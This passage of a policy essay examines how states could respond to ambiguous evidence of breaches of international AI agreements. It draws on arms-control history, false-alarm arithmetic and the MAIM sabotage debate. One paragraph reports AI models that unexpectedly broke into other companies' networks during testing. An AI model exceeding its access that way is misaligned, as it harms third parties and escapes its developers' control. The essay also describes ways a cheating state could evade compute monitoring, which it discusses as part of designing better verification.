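Country A has options between declaring a breach and ignoring its alarm. It could ask B about the data center, send inspectors, or demand that B switch the chips off for a few weeks. The third position in the debate is that governments should respond to weak evidence with steps like these and save breach findings and force for strong evidence. The threshold formula supports this position, because it applies to any response and gives a lower threshold when a mistaken response does less harm. A might therefore be justified in demanding a pause even when its evidence is far too weak to justify declaring a breach.

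Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list such steps from mild to drastic in an appendix on ambiguous findings, but do not say how likely a breach should be before a government takes each one. Their RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, is mainly about how rival states could check one another's use of thousands of AI chips without exposing secrets.

The mildest step is to request clarification. Baker and colleagues cite studies of arms control that recommend a standing commission of experts for this purpose. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to open in September 2026 might be a modest substitute. Answering a request puts almost no burden on B, but B can lie if it has breached the agreement.

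### A closer look at the data center

If B's answer doesn't resolve the doubt, inspectors can start a focused investigation, applying their usual methods more intensively to the suspect site, company or employees. They might interview more staff, check a larger sample of the chips' work, or assign more satellites and analysts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responds to some ambiguous findings by recounting all the nuclear material at a plant, which is slow and expensive.

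B never declared its data center, so the building may contain no monitoring equipment that inspectors trust. Inspectors might learn more from people who would know about a hidden facility. Baker and colleagues' list of such people includes construction crews, maintenance staff, finance staff, and the suppliers of its chips and energy. Inspectors could also test B's claim that the chips simulate the weather. In one proposed check, a small computer cluster that both sides have secured repeats part of a job and compares the results. Baker and colleagues describe this check for AI work, but it might also work for a weather simulation if B has kept the code and data and both machines round their numbers the same way.

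An innocent B would lose some staff time and face some disruption. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in this burden, because it gives operators a reason to keep their records in order. They also argue that a focused investigation partly resolves the ambiguity even when it finds nothing. How much it resolves depends on how good the inspectors are. Suppose A thought the chance of a breach was 30% before the inspection. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 8% if the inspectors would have caught a real breach 80% of the time, but only to about 26% if they would have caught one 20% of the time.

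### Reading B's code

Inspectors who are still unsure could ask to see more than the agreement normally allows. An automated compliance test would ideally output only a yes or a no, which would leak almost nothing. B could let the test release more detail, but even a few kilobytes might expose an algorithm or some of the training data. B could also let more people examine its records directly. Baker and colleagues would start with B's own employees, who may already have access, and go as far as letting foreign inspectors read the code.

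Inspectors could read B's code to check whether it simulates storms or trains a model. B could show them code that the chips had never run, so they would also need a way to match the code to the machines. Reading the code is peaceful, but A cannot undo it. The inspectors can't unlearn what they have read, so an innocent B would lose its secrets for good. That is a reason to leave this step until less intrusive checks have failed.

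### Switching off the chips

A precautionary pause is a temporary shutdown of suspect computing while an alarm is investigated, without any finding that the agreement was breached. Baker and colleagues reserve it for extreme cases. Investigators learn little from the pause itself, but a model in training stops improving while its chips are off. Country A could also check the pause from outside, because the electricity use that raised its suspicions should fall.

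Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour. At that price, turning off 100,000 of them for a month would waste about $144 million of computing. B might also miss weather forecasts or break contracts with customers. A could repay the money but not the lost time. A might also be tempted to raise alarms just to slow B down. An agreement could discourage that by limiting how long pauses last and making the accuser pay when inspectors find nothing.

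A pause covers only the chips that A knows about. Before switching them off, B could copy a partly trained model to another site and continue training it there. B could also refuse to pause, perhaps because complying would look like a confession.

A rule agreed in advance might make a pause less humiliating. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes that governments agree on warning signs that would make developers slow or pause specified work. Her examples include an unusual increase in computing use and rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. She designed this for approaching dangers rather than suspected cheating, but if a suspicious pattern of electricity use triggered a pause automatically, B could comply without admitting anything.

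### Penalties before proof

Baker and colleagues' last option is to impose part of a penalty, or all of it with some probability. They want to deter states from splitting a serious violation into a series of ambiguous ones. If B received a tenth of the full penalty for each of ten ambiguous violations, its total penalty would be the same as for one proven breach.

However, an innocent country with ten false alarms would face the same penalties, and imposing them would not help A find out what B had done. A would also be treating B as partly guilty, which could make B as suspicious of A's motives as a breach finding would. Some penalties can be reversed, such as a fine that a neutral bank holds until the investigation ends, but B could not recover three months spent without new chips.

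### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

The United States once answered a suspected North Korean breach of the 1994 Agreed Framework by negotiating a visit. Under that agreement, North Korea had frozen the facilities where it produced plutonium, and an American-led consortium had promised it fuel oil and two power reactors in return.

According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the suspicion began with 1989 satellite photographs of tunnels and pipelines near the village of Kumchang-ri. It deepened when the Americans determined that the military crew that had built North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon was also working there. Based on the amount of excavated soil, some believed that the site could hide a reactor and that the dams and pipeline would cool it. Like country A's analysts, they were guessing at a site's contents from its exterior.

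On 17 August 1998, the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed the North Korean site was the centerpiece of a revived nuclear weapons program, according to a summary in NAPSNet (1998), a news digest on Asian security. One senior official said that North Korea had not yet technically violated the agreement, because there was no evidence that it had begun pouring cement for a reactor or for a plant to extract plutonium. In the Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*, another official called the construction a violation. The Clinton administration demanded access to the site instead of declaring a breach.

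North Korea at first wanted $300 million to let the United States inspect a suspect site. On 16 March 1999 it settled for a pilot project to improve its potato harvest and agreed to a visit in May, with more to follow, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*.

Food aid was probably the larger part of what the United States gave for access. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Move Closer on Site Access* reports that American officials denied any link in public but connected the two when speaking anonymously. NTI puts the food North Korea received after the inspection at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, the amount North Korea had first demanded in cash. But the United States had given 500,000 tons in 1998 without any inspection, so the increase was 100,000 tons, worth about $50 million at the same valuation.

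Fourteen Americans spent three days at the North Korean site in May 1999. According to the State Department's account, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they crossed the underground areas repeatedly, following their own plan, and measured and filmed them. They found unfinished tunnels, mostly of bare rock, and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. In June, the State Department concluded that the site did not violate the agreement. FAS's *Kumchangni* reports that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for a plant to extract plutonium, although North Korea could have adapted them with substantial work. On this evidence, declaring a breach in August 1998 would have been a false finding.

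The visit probably helped preserve the agreement. The suspicion might have forced the United States to withdraw, and Congress had made that year's $35 million for fuel oil conditional on the president certifying that North Korea had no nuclear activities outside the deal. The inspection helped the administration meet Congress's conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. In May 2000, a second team found the tunnels still empty, as Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports.

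Kumchang-ri was in some ways an easy case. North Korea needed food because of a famine, while a rich country B might not sell access at any price. Paying for access also gives a poor country a reason to look suspicious. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea to Open Suspected Arms Site to the U.S* (1999) reported that Republican critics called the deal a "reward for bad behavior". Skeptics suspected that North Korea had removed equipment before the visit, because satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site. The State Department replied that construction had not reached the stage when nuclear equipment would be expected.

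Clearing one site also did not show that the rest of North Korea was complying. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Discloses Secret Nuclear Arms Program* reports that in October 2002, a senior North Korean official admitted to a secret nuclear weapons program after American diplomats presented their evidence. Similarly, if A's inspectors found a real weather simulation in B's data center, they would learn little about the rest of B's territory.

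### What inspectors learn by accident

The Americans at Kumchang-ri saw empty tunnels, but a working data center contains far more that its owner might want to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the risk of exposing such secrets to inspectors has prevented many arms agreements. In their mathematical model, inspections must be intrusive enough to give a cheat a sufficient chance of getting caught, but limited enough that the inspecting state would not gain more by using what it learns to attack or build up its own arms than by keeping the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no agreement that depends on inspections can survive. In the model, some agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

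Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that an innocent state never looks guilty. They note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a higher rate would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state could be punished even if it complied. This supports the third position, since an agreement can tolerate more false alarms if they lead to questions and visits rather than penalties.

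In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. He imagines an American–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Inspectors checking the size of a run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which data centers do national security work. They could store harmless-looking records until a later AI system could extract more from them. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and its rivals demand even more access.

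Good inspection design can reduce the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections of their own factories either, according to Coe and Vaynman. The later treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

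Daley wants a similar separation for AI, in which the inspected country can verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He says it is conjecture whether this would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues also think it will be possible to evade much of the monitoring technology until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, a closer inspection of B's data center will probably expose sensitive material to more people.

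### When B refuses

B might therefore refuse an inspection or a pause even if it had complied. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq did this before the 2003 war. The agency in charge of hiding Iraq's weapons programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The inspections that could have cleared him would also have shown his enemies how to reach him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. But senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons programs.

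Refusing an inspection is evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty countries refuse more often than innocent ones. Suppose again that A puts the chance of a breach at 30%, and that a guilty B would refuse inspection 90% of the time. If an innocent B would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of a breach to about 79%. If B has valuable secrets to protect, and so would refuse 60% of the time even when innocent, a refusal raises the chance only to about 39%. A can therefore learn more from a refusal if it first offers an inspection that an innocent country could safely accept.

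If B agrees to give access, A could make the opposite mistake and treat that as a sign of innocence. In December 1998, an American official took North Korea's willingness to allow access to the tunnels at Kumchang-ri as a hint that there was probably nothing there (NAPSNet 1998). The official was right, but a guilty country with time to move its equipment could also allow access.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could either treat refusal as a sign of a serious violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make refusal itself a violation. The second option is safer for an innocent B, because A could declare with near-certainty that B had broken its duty to admit inspectors, without claiming that B had trained a forbidden model. The penalty would have to reflect this smaller offence, or B could be punished for a violation that nobody had shown it committed.

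### Short deadlines and leaks

The Americans entered the tunnels nine months after the New York Times article. They had time because intelligence agencies thought the project was two to six years from completion, but a large training run could be over within a few months. Daley cautions that finding a forbidden run after its developers have trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He wants the parties to agree in advance on a fast way to challenge a suspicious run.

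Leaders who think they have only days might skip the questions and inspections and go straight to sabotage. In an emergency, A could instead start by asking B to pause its chips, although Baker and colleagues place this step near the end of their list. At $2 an hour each, stopping 100,000 chips for two days would cost about $10 million. If B agreed, A could ask its questions while the chips were off. If B refused, A would have lost some time and still not know what the chips were doing.

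A also has to keep its suspicions from becoming a public verdict. By 3 September 1998, press reports had changed North Korea's image from a starving country to a fearsome nuclear power, as Kenneth Quinones complained in the Korea Times (Quinones (1998), in *North Korea's "New" Nuclear Site*). A day earlier, members of Congress had moved to cut or restrict funding for the 1994 agreement, months before any American entered the tunnels. The leak was one cause, and the rocket North Korea had fired over Japan on 31 August was another.

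Secrecy had also done some damage. Most congressional leaders learned of the digging only in early August, and the briefings left members of both parties convinced that the administration was "in denial", according to a congressional staffer quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Framework Funds Endangered by North Korean Missile Test, Digging*. Telling legislators earlier might have kept their trust but would have given more people the chance to leak. Regular short-notice inspections in every country might help with both problems, because a visit to B's data center would then be less newsworthy and need not begin with an accusation.

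## How often would findings be wrong?

There have been no findings under AI agreements, so there is no record of how often they are false. An example with invented numbers can still show what that depends on.

Suppose an agreement covers 200 data centers and one site in 500 is in breach in any given year. That is 0.4 breaches a year, or two every five years. The monitoring system raises an alarm at 90% of the sites that are in breach and at 2% of the sites that are not. It therefore produces an average of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 true alarms and 199.6 × 0.02 ≈ 4.0 false ones a year. The chance that any one alarm means a breach is 0.36 / (0.36 + 4.0), or about 8%.

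This monitoring system is fairly good, since it correctly clears 98% of innocent sites, but most of its alarms are false because innocent sites outnumber guilty ones by about 500 to 1. Over ten years the parties would see about 44 alarms, of which 40 would be false. A government with a 1% threshold would declare a breach every time, making 40 false findings to catch three or four real breaches. A government with a 20% threshold would not declare a breach on any of these alarms without more evidence.

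The result depends heavily on how common cheating is. The chance that an alarm was true would rise to 48% if one site in 50 were in breach, and fall below 1% if one in 5,000 were. Nobody knows how common cheating would be under an AI agreement, and it would depend partly on the agreement itself, because states cheat more when they expect to get away with it. Two analysts could agree on everything in a satellite image of country B's data center and still disagree about whether the alarm is true, because one of them thinks B is more likely to cheat.

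### A second check

Suppose that inspectors follow up each alarm with a different method, which also catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, the second confirms 0.32 true alarms a year and only 0.08 false ones. About 80% of the confirmed alarms are then real breaches. But requiring both methods to agree nearly doubles the number of missed breaches, from one every 25 years to one every 13.

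The improvement shrinks quickly if the two methods share a source of error. For example, if the first check flagged an innocent site because of a wrong guess about its chips, a second check that relied on the same guess would flag it too.

| Second check | True alarms left per year | False alarms left per year | Chance that an alarm means a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 3.99 | 8% |
| Fully independent | 0.32 | 0.08 | 80% |
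| Repeats the first check's mistake for one false alarm in ten | 0.32 | 0.47 | 41% |
| Repeats it for half of false alarms | 0.32 | 2.04 | 14% |

If the second check repeats even a tenth of the first check's false alarms, a confirmed alarm is more likely to be false than true.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six "largely independent" ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The technical methods need years of development, so an agreement signed soon would rely mostly on the other three. Evidence from these can come from the same source without anyone noticing. The whistleblower who approaches the inspectors may also be the unnamed source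 in an intelligence report, and two agencies that agree about a building may have bought the same satellite pictures.

### What power use and chip counts leave out

The 2% false-alarm rate is a guess, and the real rate could be much higher, because outsiders can measure very little that distinguishes a forbidden training run from permitted work.

A chip count shows the most computing a site could do. How much it does depends on utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the engineers achieve. If country A assumes 40% utilization and the true figure is 20%, A will believe that country B has performed twice as many operations as it has. A legal run that used 60% of the permitted total would look like 120%, a violation. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's utilization and power use among the problems researchers still have to solve.

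Power use shows that the chips are busy, but not what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it "likely difficult" to identify a chip's work from outside measurements such as power use when a government is trying to hide it. They think it might become feasible if inspectors could see the code for a time, because the inspectors would learn what measurements known jobs produce on the same machines.

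Training is especially hard to tell apart from running finished models for customers, because both use the same chips to do much the same arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a model produces large numbers of answers and the developer adjusts it according to how well they score. Much of the computing goes into producing the answers, which is also what a model does when it serves customers. The steady power use at B's site looked suspicious because customers ask fewer questions at night. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with work that isn't urgent, such as summarizing millions of documents, and one that was cheating could slow its training at night to imitate the drop in demand.

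Scher and Thiergart suggest a way around this problem. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer questions send out little more than text. An agreement could therefore let a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. Such a group could serve customers but would be very inefficient as part of a large training run. Inspectors would check the connections instead of guessing what the chips are being used for. This would help only at sites that inspectors can enter.

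Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers, which would catch more cheats but also produce more false alarms. If the parties in the example monitored 2,000 sites instead of 200, and the number of real breaches stayed the same, there would be 40 false alarms a year, and the chance that any given alarm was correct would fall below 1%.

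An AI system may also do something abroad that its government never intended. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal testing, as Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. If investigators correctly traced such an intrusion to a laboratory in country B, they might still not know who, if anyone, had intended it. As with a company that hides a training run, whether a finding against B's government was false would depend on whether the agreement made governments responsible for their laboratories.

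### The 150-kiloton charges

Governments have misjudged evidence of this kind before. The closest precedent for A's electricity estimate is a dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans estimated the power, or yield, of Soviet tests from the seismic waves that reached stations in other countries. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general form of the equation they used:

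magnitude = *A* + *B* log(yield) + correction for the site

Here *A* and *B* are constants that the Americans worked out from their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Nevada lies over unusually hot rock, which absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so a Soviet explosion sent out a stronger wave than an American one of the same yield. Without a large enough correction, the formula overestimated Soviet yields. The Americans had seen this problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for their own 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

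After the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force reported Soviet tests well above it. Its scientific reviewers agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. This one-sided precaution is risky because leaders receiving such an estimate may not know that their experts have already exaggerated it for safety. They would count the same danger twice if they also lowered their threshold for finding a breach because missing one would be terrible.

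From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. With the best available correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but van der Vink and Paine point out that the estimates would be expected to scatter that much even if every test had been legal. Random error alone would make about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons look larger. About as many American tests seemed to break the limit when measured by the same methods.

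In 1988 the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained the charge to Congress by saying that the United States considered violations likely because it could not verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviets were complying. But weak evidence of compliance is different from evidence of a violation. If A cannot tell from its instruments whether B has cheated, then A should not change its estimate of how likely B is to have cheated.

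The Americans judged their own testing more generously. That year, Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch a demonstration of an on-site measuring method that the Reagan administration preferred to seismology. The method measured the yield of an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons. The State Department declared that the test had conformed to the limit. This was quite possibly true, because the method could be wrong by 30%.

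The correction came slowly. The treaty required the two sides to exchange data about their test sites after ratification, but the United States put off ratifying it, and the exchange did not happen until June 1988. In 1990 the US government dropped the word "likely" and said instead that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had been too large. Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, recall that it took more than ten years of wrangling to change the official way of estimating Soviet yields.

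Some Americans thought the correction itself was wrong. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* describes it as the Carter administration's way of making 300-kiloton tests look legal rather than confronting Moscow. Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral either, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that ran seismic stations in Kazakhstan with Soviet scientists. But the Alaskan test shows that the bias was real. Evidence from a different type of seismic wave also put the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982 close to 150 kilotons. In *Physics Today* in 1987, Evernden and Marsh called the claims of cheating incorrect.

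The bias affected every Soviet test, so a dozen apparent violations were hardly better evidence than one. Country A could make the same mistake if it used American data centers to learn how electricity use relates to computing, then applied that relationship to Chinese chips. The remedy is also similar, in that B could run a known job at a declared site while A measured the power it used.

### An earthquake in the Kara Sea

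On 18 August 1997, the CIA warned senior American officials that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon two days earlier on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island with an old Soviet test site. Russia had signed but not yet ratified a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador to protest, and an American diplomat did the same in Moscow, according to Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*.

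American analysts watching the island had satellite photographs of test equipment going into the ground, with cables leading to nearby buildings, and one analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for earlier tests. Then seismometers recorded a small shock at almost exactly five in the morning, local time, and past Russian tests had been just as punctual.

But within about an hour, computers at a monitoring center in Virginia had placed the shock more than 60 miles out to sea. A committee of government specialists threw out the readings from Russian and Swedish stations because it considered them badly calibrated. It decided that the shock had probably happened at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert sent to policymakers left out this doubt, placed the shock at the site, and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian test.

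Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the shock had been offshore, but the Americans announced on 27 August that it had "explosive characteristics". By early September the committee had accepted that the shock happened at sea and had nothing to do with the activity on the island. The government still took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). The CIA did so in November, in its *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), but would not say for certain whether the shock was an earthquake or some other explosion.

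Richards and Kim had no such doubts. At a station in Finland, the gap between the fast and slow seismic waves was about eight seconds longer than it would have been for a blast at the test site. The relative strength of the two kinds of wave was typical of an earthquake, and an aftershock followed about four hours later.

Outside experts who reviewed the case for the CIA agreed with the analysts that Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons on the island. Russia said these involved no nuclear fission, and the United States had done similar work in Nevada that summer. The analysts' mistake was to let this activity influence how they read an unrelated shock. Such coincidences are bound to happen. Smith reports that the planned global monitoring network would have to sort through about 20,000 seismic disturbances a year. If analysts mistook one in a thousand for a nuclear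 test, they would raise 20 false alarms a year.

Outsiders helped expose the error because they had their own data. Richards and Kim count more than 10,000 seismographic stations worldwide, many of them run for research. No comparable network exists for AI. If A accused B over B's data center, very few people outside the two governments could check the claim.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of using poisons made by fungi in Afghanistan and supplying them to its allies in Laos and Cambodia, who he said were using them against rebels and villagers. The charge implied that the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 convention against biological and toxin weapons (Tucker 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*).

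Much of the evidence came from the Hmong, a people from the highlands of Laos, many of whom had fought for the CIA during the Vietnam War. Refugees described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain and made people vomit, bleed and sometimes die. They handed over leaves and bark with yellow spots. Laboratories working for the Americans reported finding fungal toxins in samples from the sites and from alleged victims.

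*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how laboratory findings undermined the case. In January 1982, a scientist at a British defense laboratory looked at one of the yellow samples under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries then examined at least 100 samples and found the same in all of them. American officials maintained the charge but now proposed that the Soviets had added pollen to help the poison stay in the lungs. One intelligence analyst called the result a "very clever, clever mixture".

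But the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots contained the same mixture, which would be unexpected if the spots came from a weapon made in a Soviet factory. The grains that researchers tested were also hollow, as pollen is after a honeybee has digested it. In March 1984, Meselson and two bee specialists saw wild honeybees in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more, while flying too high to be easily visible. Refugees who said they had witnessed chemical attacks identified bee droppings on leaves as the poison. The magazine *Distillations* reports that the spotted leaves did not have significantly more of the toxins than other plants in the region.

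The evidence does not support the charge that Haig made, although the United States never withdrew it and Tucker still treated the question as open in 2001. Tucker notes that some doctors in the refugee camps thought local diseases could not explain the symptoms, and that the American case also drew on defectors and secret intelligence. Meselson, the charge's best-known critic, had a reputation at stake, but government scientists from six countries, including the United States, could not distinguish the yellow samples from bee droppings. People in Laos suffered and died in the fighting, and the bee evidence does not rule out that someone used a chemical weapon against them.

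The two official American reports listed some 400 alleged attacks, but nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two camps, both run by former officers of the Hmong army, according to Tucker. The witnesses had also supplied the samples, so these were not independent evidence.

### The cargo of a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described a more recent mistake. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence document circulated in the American military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft had already taken off when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

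Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to rewrite the answer as a standard intelligence report. This changed only the format, but it apparently made the answer look like ordinary analysis, so readers may have assumed that someone had checked the claim.

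CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of the sources told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but nobody can know how China would have reacted. A second check also worked in this case, since a closer look at the evidence stopped the operation.

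An AI agreement would probably produce more of this kind of evidence, because analysts watching hundreds of data centers would want software to read the images and power records. If several agencies used the same model, they could all make the same mistake and treat their matching results as confirmation.

### Why famous errors do not give a rate

Nobody can calculate how often accusations are false, because there is no count of the accusations governments have made or of those that were wrong. The famous cases are the ones somebody exposed, and few people write histories of alarms that analysts correctly dismissed. The accuser in all these cases was the United States, where reporters, academics and freedom-of-information laws make mistakes easier to find. A more secretive government could make just as many mistakes without anyone learning of them. Some American accusations were right. During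 the dispute over 150 kilotons, the United States complained that a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk violated a treaty on missile defenses, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation.

Missed breaches are even harder to count. The Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not learn the program's scale until one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. The Soviet Union was therefore violating the convention when Haig accused it of doing so, though his evidence came from bees in Laos and was unrelated to the weapons program in Russia. In Iraq, intelligence agencies underestimated a nuclear weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War and then overestimated Iraq's weapons before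 the 2003 invasion.

Governments could measure some of the error rates before an agreement depended on them. Country A could have its analysts judge data centers on its own territory from the outside, then check those judgments against the work the sites were actually doing. It could also stage mock violations to see how many the analysts catch. The results would replace the invented 90% and 2% with measured figures, although a real cheat would probably hide better than a pretend one. Small trials would also leave the rates quite uncertain. If the analysts judged 100 innocent sites and raised no false alarms, their true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean about six false alarms a year at 200 sites.

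## Would a finding lead to sabotage or strikes?

Washington accused Moscow on poor evidence over its nuclear tests, yellow rain and the shock in the Kara Sea, but never attacked over any of them. Country A could tolerate quite a few mistakes under an AI agreement if the results were equally mild. But some American strategists have proposed sabotage as the normal response to a rival's dangerous AI project, and governments have bombed or invaded weaker countries over weapons those countries did not have.

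### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might overpower every other state, and that a state that lost control of one might doom them all. Because either outcome would threaten rival states' survival, they expect rivals to disable a project to build one before it succeeds, and a government that foresees this should not try.

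The threat is meant to stop bids for dominance, not AI development in general. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their name for a fully automated version of the feedback loop in which AI systems build better ones. Such a recursion might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

A rival's possible responses range from covert interference with a training run to physical strikes on data centers. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, extends the list to nuclear weapons, though he considers the extreme steps much less likely than the mild ones.

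The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, however, a government attacks before the danger arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Attacking early makes errors more likely. A government has little doubt that it has been attacked once warheads have landed on its cities, but under MAIM it acts on a forecast of what a rival's project will become.

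Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep the standoff stable. Governments would tell each other in advance which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate, so that a rival could distinguish a warning from the start of a war. They would build large data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would also show each other more of what those data centers do, eventually with the help of AI inspectors, partly to avoid disabling a site that only runs AI services for consumers.

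The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty. Country A would not have to persuade inspectors or a council that country B had crossed an agreed limit. A might have set the limit itself, and it might not announce that B had crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the risk of sabotage can deter a project whether or not anyone can trace the saboteur. A secret judgment isn't a breach finding, because nobody declares it, but it can be just as wrong, and B has no accusation to rebut. MIRI's draft treaty also lets a state use force on its own judgment, but it would require that state to explain itself publicly.

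### What a rival can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could judge each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. He imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service. American analysts mistake the stockpile for a sign that China is surging ahead, officials activate their sabotage plans, and China retaliates.

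Arnold also worries about the opposite mistake, missing a real threat. Chips and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but a rival could also advance through better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American competitors. A government that watches mainly hardware could therefore overlook a dangerous laboratory while attacking a harmless building.

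The threat of sabotage may make the evidence worse. Arnold expects states to hide their projects and spread false information that understates their progress. If A knows that a guilty B would do this, A has less reason to believe B's denials when B is innocent.

Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that no event in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch, so a country could avoid an attack by advancing in small steps. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) similarly argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no test for future harm comparable to the sensors that identified banned missiles in nuclear inspections.

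RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr concluded that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a passage Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in September 2025. They agree that poor intelligence could cause a premature attack, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that a government that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence would be frightened even without a theory of deterrence, and that agreed warnings and inspections should make it less likely to panic.

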